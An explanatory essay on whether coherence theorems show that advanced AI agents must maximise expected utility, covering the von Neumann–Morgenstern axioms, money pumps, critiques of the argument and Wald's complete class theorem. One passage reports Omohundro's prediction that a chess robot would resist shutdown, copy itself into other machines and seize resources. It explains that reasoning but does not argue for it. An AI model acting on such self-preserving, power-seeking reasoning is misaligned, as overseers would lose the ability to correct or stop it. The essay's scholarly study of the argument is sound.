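# Whether coherence arguments require advanced agents to maximise expected utility

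## What is the coherence argument about advanced AI agents?

According to coherence arguments, advanced artificial agents will behave as if they maximised expected utility, the measure economists and decision theorists usually use to rank risky options. Defenders of these arguments hold that an agent that chooses in any other way will sometimes end up with less of what it wants than it could have had, and that a sufficiently capable agent would avoid such self-defeating plans. Since 2007, writers on AI safety have used this conclusion to predict the behaviour of systems that did not yet exist.

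### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe an agent by its preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes: a sure apple is one, and so is an even chance of an orange or a plum. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = Σ L(ω) × u(ω)

Here the sum runs over the possible outcomes ω, L(ω) is the probability of ω under the lottery, and u(ω) is its utility.

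*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, assigns a utility of 1 to an apple, 2 to an orange and 0.5 to a plum. Suppose an agent with those utilities holds an apple, and someone offers to swap it for a fair coin toss that yields an orange on heads and a plum on tails. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which is more than the apple's 1, so the agent swaps, although on tails it will end up with something it likes less than the apple. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 + 1.5p, which is more than the apple's whenever p is above one third. The three utilities matter only because they set that threshold, so the agent would make the same choices if they were all multiplied by nine or increased by a million.

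Utility also differs from money. A second million dollars may improve a person's life much less than the first, so an agent may turn down a gamble that would make money on average and still be maximising expected utility.

An expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices can be represented as picking the option with the highest expected utility, for some fixed set of utilities.

### The four axioms

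In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences have this shape. The notation X ≽ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X. The agent is indifferent between them when both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X hold. The lottery pX + (1−p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. In the table, p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1.

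| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change the preference. |
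| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z for some p and q | A high enough chance of the best beats the middle option for certain, and a low enough chance does not. |

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four has a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. This function is unique up to the changes of scale just described (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Conversely, an agent that breaks any of the four is not an expected utility maximiser.

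A sensible agent can violate these axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes someone who violates completeness because they cannot compare an apple with an orange. They prefer neither, but they are not indifferent, because they would still have no preference if the apple were slightly better. His example of violating transitivity is a coffee drinker who likes sweet coffee but wants to eat less sugar. She is offered cups A, B and C, with one, two and three lumps of sugar. She cannot taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, so in each pair she prefers the cup with less sugar. She can taste the difference between A and C, and she prefers C. Her preferences are therefore A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

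The standard example of a violation of independence is the Allais paradox, which Yudkowsky gives in slightly adapted form. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that pays nothing half the time. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m) and the second requires 0.5 × u($1m) < 0.45 × u($5m), so no utility function satisfies both.

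An agent violates continuity if it prefers A to B and B to C, but will never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) imagines an AI system designed to promote wellbeing that counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and would then accept the same fixed loss to remove a 10%, 1% or 0.1% chance of that outcome.

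### Dominated strategies and money pumps

According to the coherence argument, an agent has reason not to break an axiom because it will lose things it wants if it does. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky gives the example of Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had refused every trade, she would have kept three more apples and the same number of oranges, so her strategy was dominated however much she likes oranges.

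Cyclic preferences lead to the same kind of loss by way of a money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept. Take the coffee drinker, holding cup A:

1. She prefers C to A, so she accepts a swap to C.
2. She prefers B to C, so she accepts a swap to B.
3. She prefers A to B, and pays a cent to swap back to A.

She now holds the cup she began with and is a cent poorer.

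This version works only on someone who considers each offer without looking ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards. She would pay at the last step, so accepting the second swap would leave her with A minus a cent, and she prefers C to that. She therefore takes C, declines the second swap, and loses nothing.

Gustafsson repairs the argument by asking for the money first. The agent starts with A, and the opening offer is to pay a cent to keep it and end the dealing. If she declines, she may swap A for B, and if she declines again, she may swap A for C. She would take C at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between A minus a cent and B. If she prefers A to B by more than a cent, foresight leads her to pay, although she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.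 Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open should guide each choice. Philosophers who think a rational agent can make a plan and stick to it dispute this.

Yudkowsky also describes a money pump for the Allais preferences. A coin toss decides whether the agent gets nothing or plays on for a prize set by a switch. The prize is a sure $1 million if the switch is at A and a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the agent prefers B and pays a penny to move the switch there. If it gets to play on, it now prefers the sure million and pays another penny to move the switch back. However the coin landed, the agent would have been better off leaving the switch at A.

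Gustafsson constructs money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, though the one for completeness is contested. He finds only an approximate money pump against violations of continuity, in which the agent pays a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. This is odd, but it is not a guaranteed loss.

### The argument in three steps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the argument in order to attack it. As he writes under his initials (EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*), it runs roughly as follows:

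1. There are theorems which establish that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one can represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

Thornley denies the first premise. There is also a gap between the premises, because an agent is "liable" to pursue a dominated strategy if it would lose on some possible sequence of offers, even if it never meets that sequence. The conclusion follows only if advanced agents would avoid dominated strategies in every situation someone could put them in, which is a much stronger claim than that they would avoid them in the situations that come up.

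The argument goes back to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on AI that could improve its own design. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement drives systems towards the kind of agent that von Neumann had described. He explained why in a talk that September (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). He said it is hard to argue that a system with a complicated history will obey a particular list of axioms, but easier to argue that it loses something by disobeying them. So he recast the axioms as the absence of "vulnerabilities", meaning ways of wasting time, matter, space or energy. His example was someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in circles. He claimed a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must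 behave as a rational economic agent, but Thornley finds gaps in the derivation.

Omohundro also recognised that a flaw can persist if an agent never meets the situations that expose it. He described a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. Evolution had not removed the flaw because the bird's ancestors had never met a bumper. But he thought a self-improving system would consider situations it had not yet met and remove its vulnerabilities ahead of time.

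Yudkowsky took up the argument in the following decade and gave it most of its present vocabulary. His claim is more guarded than the three-step version. He writes that cyclic preferences and the Allais switch are intuitive grounds for expecting that a theorem exists, not proofs, and for the theorem itself he points to a result in statistics by Abraham Wald. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on Arbital, a reference site he wrote for, is also guarded in its prediction about machines. It argues that strong and general optimisation should remove any inconsistency that a human could predict. The agent would then look coherent to people, even if it still had subtler inconsistencies.

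People care about the conclusion because they usually predict, as Thornley notes, that expected utility maximisers are likely to look goal-directed, seek power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. These predictions also come from Omohundro, who argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that such tendencies will appear in advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He expects that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains why the robot would resist being turned off. A robot that values winning games can't win any after someone unplugs it, so futures in which it is unplugged have very low utility, and maximising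 expected utility gives it a reason to prevent them.

### Ought to, will, and can be described as

Discussions of coherence often conflate three claims: that a rational agent ought to maximise expected utility, that an advanced agent will, and that one can describe an advanced agent as if it did.

Gustafsson defends the claim about what a rational agent ought to do. He thinks an agent's rationality should not depend on the situations it happens to face, so one possible money pump is enough to show that its preferences are irrational, however unlikely anyone is to meet it.

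The likelihood of being money-pumped matters a great deal for predictions about machines. Company boards decide by majority vote, and Bales points out that majority voting can produce cyclic preferences even when no member has them. Firms in highly competitive markets still use it, presumably because they are rarely money-pumped or because voting has other benefits. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions under which a system would repair its own preferences: it can detect the flaw, the realistic risk of loss is large enough to bother with, the prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can change what it prefers. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, possibly too weak to matter. Levine adds that competition may weed out agents that others can exploit, whether or not those agents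 try to become coherent. Predicting that advanced agents will be coherent also requires evidence about how developers train and select real systems.

Bales examines the claim about description, the weakest of the three, because a prediction of behaviour does not require any particular machinery inside the agent. Yudkowsky illustrates this claim with a hospital administrator who funds every treatment costing less than $500,000 per life saved and refuses every one costing more than $600,000. If no treatment falls in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as one of $590,000, and he may never have thought about a price.

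The chess robot is a different case because its designer chose its utility function, and the prediction that it will resist the off switch depends on what that function is. An observer who instead fits a utility function to a robot's behaviour afterwards can find one that is consistent with anything the robot did, including letting people unplug it.

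## Do the theorems usually cited say what the argument needs?

The first premise of the coherence argument is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. This is a mathematical claim, so anyone can check it against the theorems. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a large family of theorems to roughly this effect, including Cox's theorem and Wald's complete class theorem. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* also lists the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the Dutch book arguments, and other writers add Savage's theorem. Thornley, writing as EJT, checked what each result proves and concluded that none establishes the premise.

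### Theorems about preferences

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if a utility function represents them. It does not cover trades, losses or dominated strategies, so it does not show whether an agent loses anything by violating an axiom.

The theorem also takes probabilities as given, since each lottery specifies its odds. In the 1950s the American statistician Leonard Savage removed that assumption. His agent chooses between acts whose results depend on which possible world is actual. For example, the usefulness of carrying an umbrella depends on whether it rains. If the agent would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it doesn't, it evidently thinks rain is more likely than not. Savage showed that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy his axioms has a utility function and a set of probabilities,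 and picks the act with the highest expected utility.

Thornley presents Savage's result as another exact equivalence, but it shows only that agents who satisfy Savage's axioms maximise expected utility, not the reverse. One axiom requires that the agent can divide the world into possibilities as unlikely as you like, and an expected utility maximiser in a world with three possible states would fail it. So violating the axioms doesn't even show that an agent is not an expected utility maximiser, let alone that it will lose out.

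The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, concerns preferences between propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the umbrella". It also produces utilities and probabilities together. Expected utility here uses conditional probabilities, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act, as in the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The axioms also include completeness, and the theorem doesn't involve losses.

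All three are representation theorems, which establish that preferences with certain properties have a certain mathematical description. Showing that violators lose something requires a separate argument for each axiom. Money-pump arguments are meant to provide this, but they need further assumptions about how an agent responds to a sequence of offers. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* attempts this for only some of the axioms. A reader pointed out in the comments that it defends transitivity and independence, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires four axioms.

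### Theorems about beliefs

Under Cox's theorem, degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions are probabilities, perhaps on an unusual scale. Yudkowsky's example of such a condition is that learning A and then B should leave you with the same beliefs as learning B and then A. An agent could satisfy every condition without having any preferences.

The Dutch book theorems do concern losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that costs the agent money whatever happens, and a bookmaker can construct one exactly when the agent's degrees of belief violate the rules of probability. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. The agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.20, and exactly one will pay out, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

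A related theorem covers learning. Conditionalisation is the rule that, on learning E, your new confidence in H should equal your earlier confidence in H given E. Take an agent that thinks E is 50% likely, and H 60% likely given E, but that would in fact drop to 50% confidence in H on learning E. A bookmaker who knows this can proceed as follows:

1. He sells the agent a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if H is true, with a full refund if E is false.
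2. He offers an even bet of 5 cents on E, which the agent considers fair.
3. If E turns out true, he buys the ticket back for 50 cents, which the agent now considers a fair price.

The agent loses 5 cents whether or not E is true. If E is true, it loses 10 cents on the ticket and wins 5 cents on the side bet. If E is false, it gets its refund on the ticket and loses 5 cents on the side bet.

These results constrain an agent's degrees of belief but, as Thornley notes, not its preferences. The person with the Allais preferences knows every probability in the problem, so a bookmaker could find nothing wrong with their beliefs, yet no utility function fits their choices. The theorems also assume that the agent will pay its degree of belief times the stake for any ticket, which means they assume it already treats small bets as an expected utility maximiser would.

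| Result | What it assumes | What it concludes | Does it involve dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms | The agent has a utility function | No |
| Savage | Preferences over acts satisfy his axioms | The agent has utilities and probabilities | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions satisfy their axioms | The agent has utilities and conditional probabilities | No |
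| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfy certain conditions | They are probabilities on some scale | No |
| Dutch book, for probabilities | The agent bets according to its beliefs and avoids sure losses | Its beliefs obey the rules of probability | Yes, for bets |
| Dutch book, for updating | The same, over time | It updates by conditionalisation | Yes, for bets |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Each policy has a numerical score in each possible world | An undominated policy has the highest average score for some prior | Yes |

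### Omohundro's derivation

In 2007, Omohundro tried to supply the missing theorem by replacing the axioms with the absence of vulnerabilities. He wanted the theorem to hold whatever design a system started from, and in the talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007) he mentions neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers. The derivation is in an appendix to his paper.

In *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (2008), the mathematician Warren D. Smith summarised the appendix and praised it for seeming to need hardly any axioms, only the idea of not being ridiculously exploitable. In his summary, the appendix begins with the money pump argument that an unexploitable agent cannot have cyclic preferences.

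Suppose next that an agent values A at $10 and B at nothing, but will pay $6 for a lottery that gives an even chance of A or B. A bookmaker sells it the lottery for $6, tosses the coin, and buys back the prize at the agent's own valuation. He loses $4 if the prize is A and gains $6 if it is B, so he makes $1 on average. By repeating the deal, he can make as much money as he likes with near certainty. The agent must therefore value a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Finally, an agent that does so never enters a loop of trades that loses it money for nothing.

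Thornley objects that this leaves out completeness, and so confuses acyclic preferences with transitive ones. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, meaning a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of them. Nobody can get this agent to pay to trade in a circle, because it doesn't prefer C to A. But its preferences are neither transitive nor complete, so it has no utility function. Smith makes the same mistake when he writes "transitive (acyclic)", as if the words were synonyms.

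A commenter on Thornley's post tried to fix this problem. If the agent is indifferent between A and C, you can start it with C, charge a dollar to swap to B and another to swap to A, and then offer it C plus a dollar for A. It accepts, and ends up back at C with a dollar less than it started with. Thornley agreed that this works against indifference but denied that it works against a preferential gap, since the extra dollar need not make the agent prefer C plus a dollar to A.

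He also objects that Omohundro ignores continuity. Omohundro described his argument about lotteries as a simpler variant of one that the economist Jerry Green published in 1987. But Green assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence, and claimed only to have given independence qualified support. You can't use Green's argument to derive completeness or continuity from a lack of vulnerabilities, because he assumed both.

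The bookmaker's argument, as Smith presents it, has the same problem. It assumes that A and B already have numerical values, which is most of what the derivation was supposed to prove. If those values are sums of money, the argument also proves too much, because an expected utility maximiser may turn down a gamble that would make money on average.

### The dispute over the name

Several readers objected to the title of Thornley's post, *There are no coherence theorems*. The forum user habryka replied that the cited results are real theorems and plainly bear on whether an agent is coherent, even if one can dispute their assumptions. He compared the title to claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems, on the grounds that nobody has shown that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem (a result about the limits of voting systems) always hold.

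One critic proved a small theorem that derives a kind of consistency from the absence of money pumps. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, which is negative if it would want compensation, and no round trip ever costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must want compensation to go from Z back to X. But the theorem doesn't involve lotteries, so it can't establish expected utility maximisation, and it assumes an exact price for every switch, which already rules out preferential gaps.

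Thornley answered that people could use the term "coherence theorem" however they liked. On a loose definition, it covers any result that derives one property of an agent from another. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then qualifies, but it doesn't support the first premise. On a strict definition, a coherence theorem would support the premise, but nobody has proved one.

habryka also doubted that anyone held the view under attack. An extremely powerful AI could satisfy all the axioms except in one trivial matter that never comes up, and it would then technically have no utility function. Thornley replied that he was attacking something weaker, namely that every agent without a utility function would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. He thinks that this is false, and not merely unproved, because an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a rule that keeps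 it out of trouble.

I think habryka is right about the word and Thornley is right about the premise. The mistake also went beyond labelling. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro says the expected utility theorem of microeconomics shows that a system's preferences have a utility function unless the system has vulnerabilities that waste its resources. The argument needs that theorem, but von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a different one.

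### Looking for the missing theorem

Other people have since tried to prove something closer to the premise. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, deals with an agent that moves from state to state, knows exactly what each action will do, and cares only about the state it ends up in. Suppose it could move to any state at every step but always stays where it is. It chooses A over B when it starts in A, and B over A when it starts in B. Both choices can be optimal only if A and B are equally good. The same is true of every other pair, so this policy is optimal only if all final states have the same value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy has this defect exactly when its inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

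They call the theorem a toy because it involves no uncertainty and so yields no probabilities. Their proof breaks down once the agent is unsure which state it is in. Their result also doesn't establish the premise, because the agent that stays put has not obviously lost anything. If it has preferential gaps between all the states, it never ends up in a state it likes less than one it could have had.

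*Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) adds uncertainty by modelling a game with one player and infinitely many turns. The player knows the rules but not the hidden state, which settles everything left to chance. Each turn, the player gets some information, which may depend on earlier actions, and then acts. The hidden state and the whole series of actions determine the outcome. The player can rank some outcomes against each other, but not necessarily all of them.

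One strategy dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every hidden state and better in at least one. A strategy counts as utility maximisation if it is the best one available under some probabilities for the hidden states and some utilities that respect the player's ranking. The conjecture is that every strategy that isn't utility maximisation is dominated.

The post then refutes the conjecture with a game whose hidden state is a whole number. The player may refuse to play and get 0, or may pick a number by pressing a button that many times before stopping. Picking the hidden number gives −1, and picking any other gives +1. These figures only rank the outcomes, so +1 might be a cookie and −1 might be death.

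Refusing is not dominated, because each number the player might pick is the wrong one for some hidden state, and there refusing does better. But refusing is not utility maximisation either. Let a be the utility gained by winning rather than refusing, and b the utility lost by losing rather than refusing. If the hidden number is n with probability P(n), then picking n is better than refusing by

(1 − P(n)) × a − P(n) × b = a − P(n) × (a + b)

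The probabilities of infinitely many numbers have to sum to one, so some of them are arbitrarily small. There is therefore an n for which P(n) is less than a / (a + b), and picking it is better than refusing, however bad death is compared with missing a cookie.

The post considers three restrictions that might rescue the conjecture:

- If only the first action matters, the conjecture follows from the complete class theorem, but this is too narrow to support the intuitive claim.
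- If there is a fixed limit on the number of turns, the author doesn't know whether it holds.
- If every game ends but there is no fixed limit, the same counterexample applies.

The number of turns may not matter, though. If the player could name a number, the same game would take one turn, and refusing would still be undominated without maximising utility. So even a theorem about single choices has to limit the options or the possible worlds.

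A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* thought its definition of dominance was too strict, since someone who turns down every good bet because they might lose is passing up free money. The author replied that calling a bet good assumes there are odds, which are part of what the theorem is supposed to establish.

The commenter's point can be made without assuming any odds on the hidden number, if the player may choose at random and the outcomes have fixed scores. Suppose winning scores 1 and losing scores −99. A player who picks a number at random from 1 to 1,000 has at most a one in a thousand chance of losing, whatever the hidden number is. Their average score is therefore always at least 0.999 − 0.099 = 0.9, while refusing scores 0, so refusing is dominated when options are compared by average score.

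Wald's complete class theorem compares policies by their average scores in each possible world, and it allows randomised policies. It is the only one of the usually cited theorems that derives something like expected utility maximisation from the absence of dominated strategies, which is why Yudkowsky's case relies on it. Thornley accepts that the theorem is about dominance, but objects that it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, because without such preferences there would be no scores to average.

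## What does Wald's complete class theorem prove?

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, wanted a general way to compare statistical procedures, which is difficult because the best one usually depends on facts the statistician doesn't know. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1950) gives the example of accepting or rejecting a batch of manufactured goods. Accepting is better if the share of defective units is below some threshold, but checking every unit would cost too much, so the inspector checks a sample. A strict rule, which rejects the batch after a single defect, does well if the batch is bad and poorly if it is good, while a lenient rule does the opposite.

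By Wald's account, statistical theory until about 1940 dealt almost entirely with testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, using data collected in a single stage. His theory covers any set of decisions, as well as experiments in which each result affects whether to collect more data. He judges a rule by its "risk" in each possible world, meaning the average loss from wrong decisions plus the average cost of the observations. He calls one rule "uniformly better" than another if it dominates the other in risk, meaning that its risk is no higher in any possible world and lower in at least one.

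Dominance is enough to discard some rules. Suppose we have nine measurements from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, and we want to know whether its mean is below zero. One rule uses the average of the measurements, and another uses their median. If the true mean is one third, the average gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time and the median about 21%. The average is also better for every other true mean, except in a narrow band around zero where Wald counts neither answer as a mistake.

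A class of policies is complete if, for every policy outside it, some policy inside it is uniformly better. A statistician can then ignore everything outside the class. The set of all policies is trivially complete, so the aim is to find a smaller one. Wald credits the concept to the statistician Erich Lehmann, who found such a class for one kind of hypothesis test. Soon afterwards, *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) gave a far more general answer, the class of policies that are Bayes-optimal for some prior. It showed that every policy outside this class has a counterpart inside it that is at least as good in every possible world. Wald's 1950 book adds that the counterpart is strictly better in at least one.

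Wald did not intend the theorem as a defence of priors. He thought that in many problems statisticians can't assume a prior exists, and that when one does exist they usually don't know it. In such cases he considered it reasonable to choose a minimax policy, which minimises the worst-case risk.

### The finite case

The theorem is simplest when everything is finite, the case that the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski explains in *Complete Class* (2018). It has four ingredients:

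- There are finitely many possible worlds θ, and the agent doesn't know which is actual.
- The agent makes an observation x, which has probability P(x | θ) in world θ.
- The agent takes an action a, which scores s(θ, a) in world θ.
- A policy π gives the probability π(a | x) of taking action a after observing x.

The average score of a policy in world θ is

S(θ, π) = Σₓ P(x | θ) Σₐ π(a | x) s(θ, a)

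and the list of these averages, one for each possible world, is the policy's score vector. The theorem takes the scores s(θ, a) as given.

The theorem starts with the probabilities P(x | θ), which may look suspicious in a supposed foundation for probability. Demski removes them by making the possible worlds more detailed. For example, a single world in which the temperature is zero and the thermometer sometimes reads one becomes two worlds, one in which the thermometer reads zero and another in which it reads one. Each world then determines what the agent will observe, so every P(x | θ) is either 0 or 1.

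One of Wald's examples, recast as a coin game, illustrates score vectors. The coin's probability of landing heads is either one third or two thirds. The agent sees two tosses and guesses which probability is correct, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Policy | Average score if heads comes up 1/3 of the time | Average score if heads comes up 2/3 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
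| Guess 2/3 after two heads, otherwise 1/3 | 8/9 | 4/9 |
| Guess 1/3 after two tails, otherwise 2/3 | 4/9 | 8/9 |
| Go by the majority, and guess at random after one head and one tail | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ignore the tosses and guess at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The policy of going by the majority dominates the policy of ignoring the tosses. The first four policies are all Pareto efficient over possible worlds, so dominance gives no reason to choose one over another.

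In its finite form, the theorem says that if there are finitely many possible worlds, observations and actions, and the agent may randomise, then every policy that is Pareto efficient over possible worlds is Bayes-optimal for some prior. In other words, for every such policy there are non-negative weights p(θ), summing to one, for which it maximises Σ p(θ) S(θ, π) among available policies.

In the coin game, the three middle policies are all Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives each possible world a weight of one half. Each averages 2/3 under that prior. Always guessing 1/3 is Bayes-optimal for any prior that gives that world a weight of at least 80%.

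An agent can satisfy the theorem without consulting a prior. For example, going by the majority, with a random guess after a tie, is also a minimax policy. Someone could choose it just to avoid a bad worst case, without considering how likely each world is, and it would still be Bayes-optimal for the even prior. Wald shows that, under general conditions, a minimax policy is Bayes-optimal for a "least favourable" prior, one under which the best achievable average is as low as possible.

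When the agent has to guess which of two possible worlds it is in, as here, every Bayes-optimal policy uses some threshold h. The agent guesses the second world if the data are more than h times as likely there as in the first, and the first world if they are less than h times as likely. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had already proved that such policies are efficient for any positive, finite h. Wald describes his own result as in a sense the converse, since it shows that every efficient policy has this form.

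In the finite case, every inefficient policy is dominated by some efficient one, and every efficient policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The Bayes-optimal policies therefore form a complete class, which gives the theorem its name. Some of these policies may be inefficient, because a prior can give some possible worlds no weight.

### The proof

If there are n possible worlds, a score vector is a point in n-dimensional space. The proof Demski gives is about the shape of the set of points the agent can achieve.

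1. **The achievable score vectors form a convex set.** A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose one policy has score vector u and another has v. The agent can follow the first with probability t and the second otherwise, and its average score in every world is then t times the first policy's score plus (1 − t) times the second's. Varying t from 0 to 1 produces every point on the line between u and v.

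2. **No improvement on an efficient policy is achievable.** Let e be the score vector of an efficient policy. Let Q be the set of all points, achievable or not, that are higher than e in at least one world and lower in none. If any point in Q were achievable, the policy would not be efficient. So Q and the achievable set have no point in common. Q is convex too.

3. **A hyperplane separates the two sets.** A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent in higher dimensions. By a standard theorem of geometry, one can always place a hyperplane between two convex sets that don't meet. This means there are numbers w(θ), not all zero, and a constant c, such that Σ w(θ) v(θ) is at most c for every achievable point v and at least c for every point in Q. The numbers w(θ) make up the normal vector, which is perpendicular to the hyperplane. The point e is achievable,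 but there are also points in Q as close to it as you like, so Σ w(θ) e(θ) must be exactly c.

4. **None of the weights w(θ) is negative.** Suppose the weight for some world were negative. Take e and raise its score in that world alone. The new point is in Q, but its weighted sum is below c, which contradicts step 3.

5. **The rescaled weights are the prior.** Divide each w(θ) by their total, so that they sum to one. By step 3, no achievable point has a higher weighted average than e, which means that the efficient policy is Bayes-optimal for this prior.

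Wald's proof instead treats the decision as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, who picks the possible world. The proof starts with a policy that isn't Bayes-optimal for any prior. It rates every policy by how much it beats this one in each world, then chooses a policy whose worst margin is as large as possible. The original policy's margin over itself is zero in every world, so the chosen policy's worst margin must be at least zero. By the minimax theory that von Neumann developed for games, the chosen policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The original policy isn't, so their scores must differ in some world, and the chosen policy must be strictly better there. Wald concedes that Nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to do badly, but the proof doesn't depend on this.

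His book also covers infinite problems, some of which have no efficient policy. Suppose there is only one possible world, and the agent names a positive whole number n and loses 1/n. Naming a larger number is always better, so every choice is dominated. With infinitely many possible worlds, the complete class in Wald's most general result has to include policies that only approach Bayes-optimality along a sequence of priors. He needs further restrictions to show that policies that are Bayes-optimal for a single prior are enough. A year later, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, returned to the finite case to characterise the smallest complete class, which consists of exactly the efficient policies.

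### Why the theorem depends on randomisation

Demski illustrates the theorem with two possible worlds and no observations. Three of the available actions have the scores below, and p is the prior weight of the first world.

| Action | Score in world 1 | Score in world 2 | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 10 − 9p |
| C | 10 | 1 | 1 + 9p |

B has a higher average than A whenever p is below 8/9, and C does whenever p is above 1/9. Every p meets at least one of these conditions, so A is not Bayes-optimal for any prior.

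If the agent has to pick one of the three without randomising, A is still undominated, because it is better than B in world 1 and better than C in world 2. A cautious agent could sensibly choose A, which guarantees a score of 2, while each of the others might score only 1. So without randomisation, an efficient policy may not be Bayes-optimal for any prior, and the theorem is false. The proof fails at the first step, because three separate points don't form a convex set.

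If the agent can toss a fair coin to decide between B and C, its average score is (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5 in both worlds, so the coin toss dominates A. The coin needn't be fair, since any mixture that picks B with a probability between 1/9 and 8/9 has an average score above 2 in both worlds. With mixtures allowed, the efficient policies are B, C and all mixtures of the two. Their score vectors lie on the straight line from (1, 10) to (10, 1), where the two scores add up to 11. The normal vector of that line is (1, 1), which rescales to a prior of one half for each world. Under this prior, B, C and every mixture of them average 5.5.

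An agent with a prior never needs to randomise, because the average score of a mixture can't be higher than that of the best action in it. An agent that rejects A because a coin toss between B and C dominates it could therefore choose B or C without tossing a coin. The theorem requires only that the coin toss was available.

This condition is usually easy to meet. In the coin-guessing game, the agent could go by the first toss alone and again score 2/3 in both worlds without randomising. When the two tosses differ, heads and tails are equally likely to have come first in both worlds, so the order of the tosses serves as a fair coin. Any other observation that has known odds and is irrelevant to the decision will serve the same purpose.

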